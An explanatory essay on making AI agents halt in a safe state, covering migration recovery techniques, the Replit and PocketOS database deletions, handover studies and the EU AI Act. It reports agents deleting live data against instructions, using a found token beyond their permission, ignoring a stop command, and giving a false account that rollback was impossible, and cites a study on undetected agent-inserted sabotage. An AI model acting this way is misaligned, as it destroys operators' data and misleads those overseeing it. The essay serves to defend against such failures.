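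The order of the steps also depends on who is nearby. Holding still is usually better than dropping a heavy load, but if the arm is pressing someone against a wall, holding still keeps them trapped. Brakes that lock when the power fails would also keep them trapped, so people nearby need a way to release them and move the arm by hand.

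## AI agents and the legal duty to halt in a safe state

Stopping an AI agent can leave a company's records half changed, just as freezing a robot arm can leave someone pinned. The agent may have sent 60 of 100 payments, or taken a faulty server out of service without starting its replacement. The harm can grow after the agent stops, because customers keep placing orders and other programs keep using the records.

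### A database migration stopped after step three

Suppose a car rental company asks an agent to move its bookings from an old database table to a new one. The agent has four steps:

1. Create the new table.
2. Copy the existing bookings into it, and have the database keep the copy up to date.
3. Change the website so that it saves new bookings in the new table only.
4. Change the rental desks' software so that it reads the new table.

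If an operator stops the agent after step two, the company keeps using the old table. If the operator stops it after step three, the website saves bookings that the desks can't see. At 20 bookings a minute, 600 are missing from the desks' screens after half an hour, and staff may give the same cars to other people. Step four would fix this in seconds. Restoring both the database and the website to their state before the migration would also make the system consistent, but it would delete the 600 bookings.

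Engineers have several ways to make an interruption less harmful.

| Protection | What it preserves here | What it doesn't solve |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint, a saved copy of the data at one moment | Every booking made before the copy | The 600 bookings made since |
| Atomic transaction, a group of changes that the database makes completely or not at all | The old records, if the agent stops partway through the group | Changes outside the database, such as those to the website |
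| Repeatable step, which has the same effect whether it runs once or twice | A safe way to continue when nobody knows whether step three finished | A step that was wrong the first time |
| Compensating action, a new change that offsets an earlier one | The 600 bookings, if someone copies them into the old table | Anything people did before the correction |
| Tested rollback, a rehearsed return to the previous version | A route back that takes a known time | Data that no copy contains |

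For payments, a repeatable step might give each transfer a unique reference so that the bank ignores duplicate requests. A refund is a compensating action, but the recipient may already have spent the money. None of these protections can recall an email, make a leaked password secret again or return a car that has left with the wrong customer.

The operator also has to restore the parts together. If the operator restores only the old website, it goes back to saving new bookings in the old table, while the 600 stay in the new one. Neon, a company that sells database snapshots, warns of the same mismatch in applications that agents build. It recommends saving an agent's conversation history and other working state together with the database, so that the agent can resume after an interruption.

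### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission. On 18 July 2025 he posted that it had deleted his live database during this "code freeze". According to Fortune (2025), this wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

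When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent wrongly replied that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's post of 19 July reporting that the rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback would reverse database changes.

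A false message like this can do more damage than the deletion. An operator who believes it may spend days rebuilding records by hand, or keep using the system until the old copies expire. Lemkin later told Fortune that he would have challenged it had he known then what he had since learned.

The agent's output also included the explanation that it had "panicked" at empty query results. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can generate a plausible account of its actions whether or not the account is accurate.

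Replit's chief executive announced separate development and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The recovery procedure has also changed, and Replit now tells users that a rollback leaves the database unchanged by default and that the live database must be restored separately. Only Replit's support staff can recover the data that this restore replaces. Someone who learned the procedure in 2025 could therefore roll back the code and wrongly assume that the data had been rolled back too.

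### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted its live database, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The founder published his own account while the data was still missing. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

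1. The agent, a coding tool called Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it met a mismatch in login credentials.
2. It searched for another credential and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to manage web addresses.
3. With that token, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. In a later message, the agent attributed this to a guess that the deletion would affect only the test environment.
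4. The volume held the live data. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so they disappeared as well.

The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. This improvised degraded mode worked only because other companies' systems held traces of the same bookings.

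More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had recovered it by 27 April, apparently in full. Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company also keeps offsite copies for disasters, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. As with Replit, recovery was more likely than the operator first had reason to believe.

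Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to cancel the deletion, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. A Railway employee explained this difference in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume another customer lost on 13 April, and said that API deletions were permanent. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both kinds of deletion.

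In July 2026 the Russian news site SecurityLab reported a similar case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data.

### Agent, permissions or backups

Describing all this as AI deleting a database combines several failures that have different remedies.

| Incident | Agent | Permissions | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Changed live data against instructions and gave false advice about recovery | A development agent could alter the live database, and only a written instruction forbade it | The rollback worked, but the operator had reason to think it wouldn't |
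| PocketOS | Deleted a volume without checking what it held | A token meant for web addresses could delete live data | Backups shared a volume with the data, but offsite copies existed |

Crane and Railway disagree about the permissions. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full authority. Abdelwahab said narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

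A similar dispute followed a December 2025 interruption to Cost Explorer, an Amazon tool for tracking cloud spending. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon's coding agent had deleted and recreated a customer-facing system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and said that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem.

Both accounts can be true, because the agent chose its action from those its role allowed. Fixing permissions is usually more dependable than fixing the agent. If the PocketOS token had covered only web addresses, the agent's bad guess would have produced an error message. A more careful agent with the same token would still have left live data exposed to the next mistake or to a thief. But the need for narrower permissions doesn't excuse the agent, which took a drastic step that nobody had requested.

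### What studies show about taking over from agents

Researchers have studied parts of this kind of takeover, but none of the studies here measured how long people took to regain their understanding of a live system.

*Handoff Debt* (2026) measured how much work AI models do to rediscover what an earlier agent had done. When a coding agent stopped partway through a task, another model continued from either the code alone or the code with summary notes. The notes reduced the median number of actions by 30 to 46%, depending on which model took over, and raised the share of tasks solved by 1.7 to 9.4 percentage points. The best handover format differed between models, so a format that suits a model may not suit a person.

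The quality of the handover summary also matters. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people worked on several tasks under time pressure and interruptions, then wrote reports for a successor. The researchers paired 13 of these reports with the system's records of the same moment. Handover reports that combined the two sources preserved more useful information than either source alone. Reports from a language model that simply summarised both sources had similar estimated usefulness to those from a method that first compared the facts and flagged conflicts, but they contained substantially more misinformation.

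Nobody tried to resume the tasks from these reports, so their usefulness to a person is an estimate. The finding still suggests that people should treat an agent's own account, such as the message Lemkin received, as one source and check it against the system's records.

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied how many agents a person supervises. Of 14 experienced developers they interviewed, eight usually ran three sessions at once, and one described sending small jobs to 20. The researchers then tested a planning tool and a dashboard with 16 developers, who completed short coding tasks at a 63% higher rate when using them and supervised about one more agent at their busiest moment. The developers did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. Such tools can therefore increase the number of agents that might fail at once without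 making the person better at handling the failures.

People may also fail to notice that they need to take over. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% missed sabotage that an agent had inserted into their code. Even with an explicit warning from a monitor, 56% accepted the malicious code.

The evidence on loss of skill is weaker. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026) draws on work as a reliability engineer at Anthropic. Palcuie considers AI excellent at searching logs but still poor at telling causes from coincidences, and discusses how teams can use it without eroding their expertise. This practitioner's judgement doesn't show how fast engineers lose the ability to diagnose faults themselves. Bainbridge's argument implies some loss, but how much engineers lose in this work is unknown.

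There is no evidence from operators under real stress. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) examined 17 developers, 12 of them from one company, who gave agents fairly small tasks and could often wait until afterwards to check the work. Bishop's participants were under time pressure, but no customers were waiting and no real data was at risk. If startle and surprise affect engineers as they affect pilots, studies in calm conditions underestimate how hard these takeovers are.

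### The EU AI Act

Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act set rules for stopping and backups, but only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". Article 15 requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Redundancy may provide this robustness, and may include "backup or fail-safe plans".

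The Act does not define a safe state. On a narrow reading, an agent is in a safe state once it stops issuing commands, even if 600 bookings have vanished from the rental desks. On a broader reading, the activity it was controlling must be safe too. The broader reading fits Article 14 better, because the article's stated purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and all three can still be at risk after the agent stops. But Article 14 requires its measures only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could dispute how much of the surrounding activity the stop procedure has to cover.

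Article 15 uses the word "may", so it does not make a backup compulsory in every case. But where an activity cannot stop safely without a backup, a provider could hardly satisfy Article 14 without supplying one. Neither article sets a time limit for reaching the safe state. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not specify how many.

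The Act's high-risk list includes safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. An agent that controls part of a power grid could therefore fall under Articles 14 and 15. These articles would probably not have covered the Replit or PocketOS deletions, because an agent that edits a rental company's database generally would not count as high-risk.

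The duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but Cooley reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. For high-risk AI embedded in products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing and rental firms.

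Aviation rules can be more specific about the state an aircraft must be in when its automation stops. The US rule on airliner autopilots, 14 CFR 25.1329, requires a quick disconnect control for each pilot. It also limits how much the flight path may change when the automation disconnects, with a stricter limit for normal conditions than for rare ones. Engineers can test this by disconnecting the autopilot and measuring how the aircraft responds. But pilots can still lose control after a smooth disconnection, as they did on Air France 447.

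A stop control also doesn't show the operator what the machine is doing. NASA's human-system standard, one of Mavridou and colleagues' sources, has separate requirements for showing the automation's status and announcing mode changes.

The International Maritime Organization has been drafting a non-mandatory code for autonomous ships, scheduled for adoption in May 2026. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes a remote operator who steps in when the automation can't resolve a situation and returns the vessel to a safe state. The review found that unsafe human actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. The draft code covers human factors and connectivity. Both matter for any remote stop, and a ship that has lost its link can't receive the command.

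### Requirements that a company can test

The incidents and studies suggest five requirements for any agent whose work can't always be stopped safely. A company can test each one on a copy of its system.

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| A current summary of the system's state | Stop the agent at a random point. An engineer who hasn't followed the job must say which steps are finished and what to do next, within the time budget. |
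| One known holding action | Use it after each step, and during the long ones. No record may disappear, and no payment may go out twice. |
| Independent access | Switch off the agent and its supplier's service. Staff must restore the data with their own credentials. |
| Enough staff for simultaneous failures | Stop every agent at once. The last one must reach a safe state within its time budget. |
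| Drills with the AI removed | Introduce a fault that staff don't expect. They must diagnose and repair it without AI tools. |

The summary should come from system records, with the agent's explanation labeled as such. Mitchell and colleagues point out that supervisors have to track an agent's goals, plan and earlier actions, and that current interfaces aren't designed to help them do this. A stressed operator needs to see only the last completed step, any change still under way, and anything irreversible, rather than a full log.

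In the booking example, the holding action could be to cut off the agent's access and pause new bookings. This costs sales, but it prevents more invisible bookings while the operator decides whether to run step four. If no single action is safe after every step, the engineers should redesign the job or have someone supervise the dangerous part.

The holding action must also work without the agent's cooperation. Crane describes an earlier case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. Revoking the agent's credentials at the hosting company is more dependable than telling it to stop. Backups also need to be stored where those credentials can't reach them.

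Staffing depends on how many agents can fail at once, as it did for the remote assistants who served San Francisco's robotaxis. Suppose 12 agents lose the same AI service, three engineers are on duty, and each recovery takes one engineer 15 minutes. It will take an hour to make all the agents safe. If the time budget is 30 minutes, the company needs six engineers or must run no more than six agents. It could also give the agents an automatic holding action, which would probably cost less than either.

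These measures have other drawbacks. Separate backups take up storage, drills take engineers away from other work, and narrowly limited credentials make agents stop more often to request access. A small company may reasonably skip most of these measures for an experiment that holds no customer data.

For deletions, Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. Railway chose the 48-hour delay. The delay is probably the better general protection, because it still works after a careless approval. But it requires someone to notice the mistake within two days, and it keeps data that a company may have wanted to erase immediately. For a live database, using both is worth the inconvenience.

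### When to let the agent continue

Companies are giving agents more emergency work. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reports that agents help small teams find the causes of faults and repair them faster. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, summarises a proposal by the software developer Boris Tane to make agents the first responders to every alert. The agents would call a person only for a problem they couldn't solve, after collecting the evidence.

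This has advantages, because an agent can act at any hour and already has a record of the steps it has taken. If the only problem is a supervisor's lost connection, letting the agent run step four is safer than stopping it after step three.

A rough calculation shows when it makes sense to let an agent continue. Suppose halting a job halfway always requires two hours of repair work. Letting the agent finish requires none if it is working correctly, but 100 hours if it isn't. Continuing then means less repair work on average only if the chance that the agent is wrong is below 2%. If a holding action reduces the repair time after a halt to ten minutes, the threshold falls to about 0.17%. A company that prepares better for interruptions therefore has less reason to let an agent it doubts continue.

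An operator can rarely estimate that chance to within a few percentage points, so it is more practical to judge by the source of the fault. If a server has failed but the agent's actions still match the system's records, the agent can continue to the next safe stopping point. If the agent has misidentified the live database or repeated a failed repair, its next step is likely to be based on the same mistake.

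Hochstein worries most about an agent that tries to repair a complex fault instead of calling for help, makes the system worse and keeps trying. The people who eventually step in then have to understand both the original fault and the agent's changes while it is still making more. This is a forecast, but Abdelwahab observes that an agent tends to keep going after it has made a mistake. Staff should therefore cut off the agent's access before diagnosing the fault, as pilots disconnect a malfunctioning autopilot before working out why it failed.
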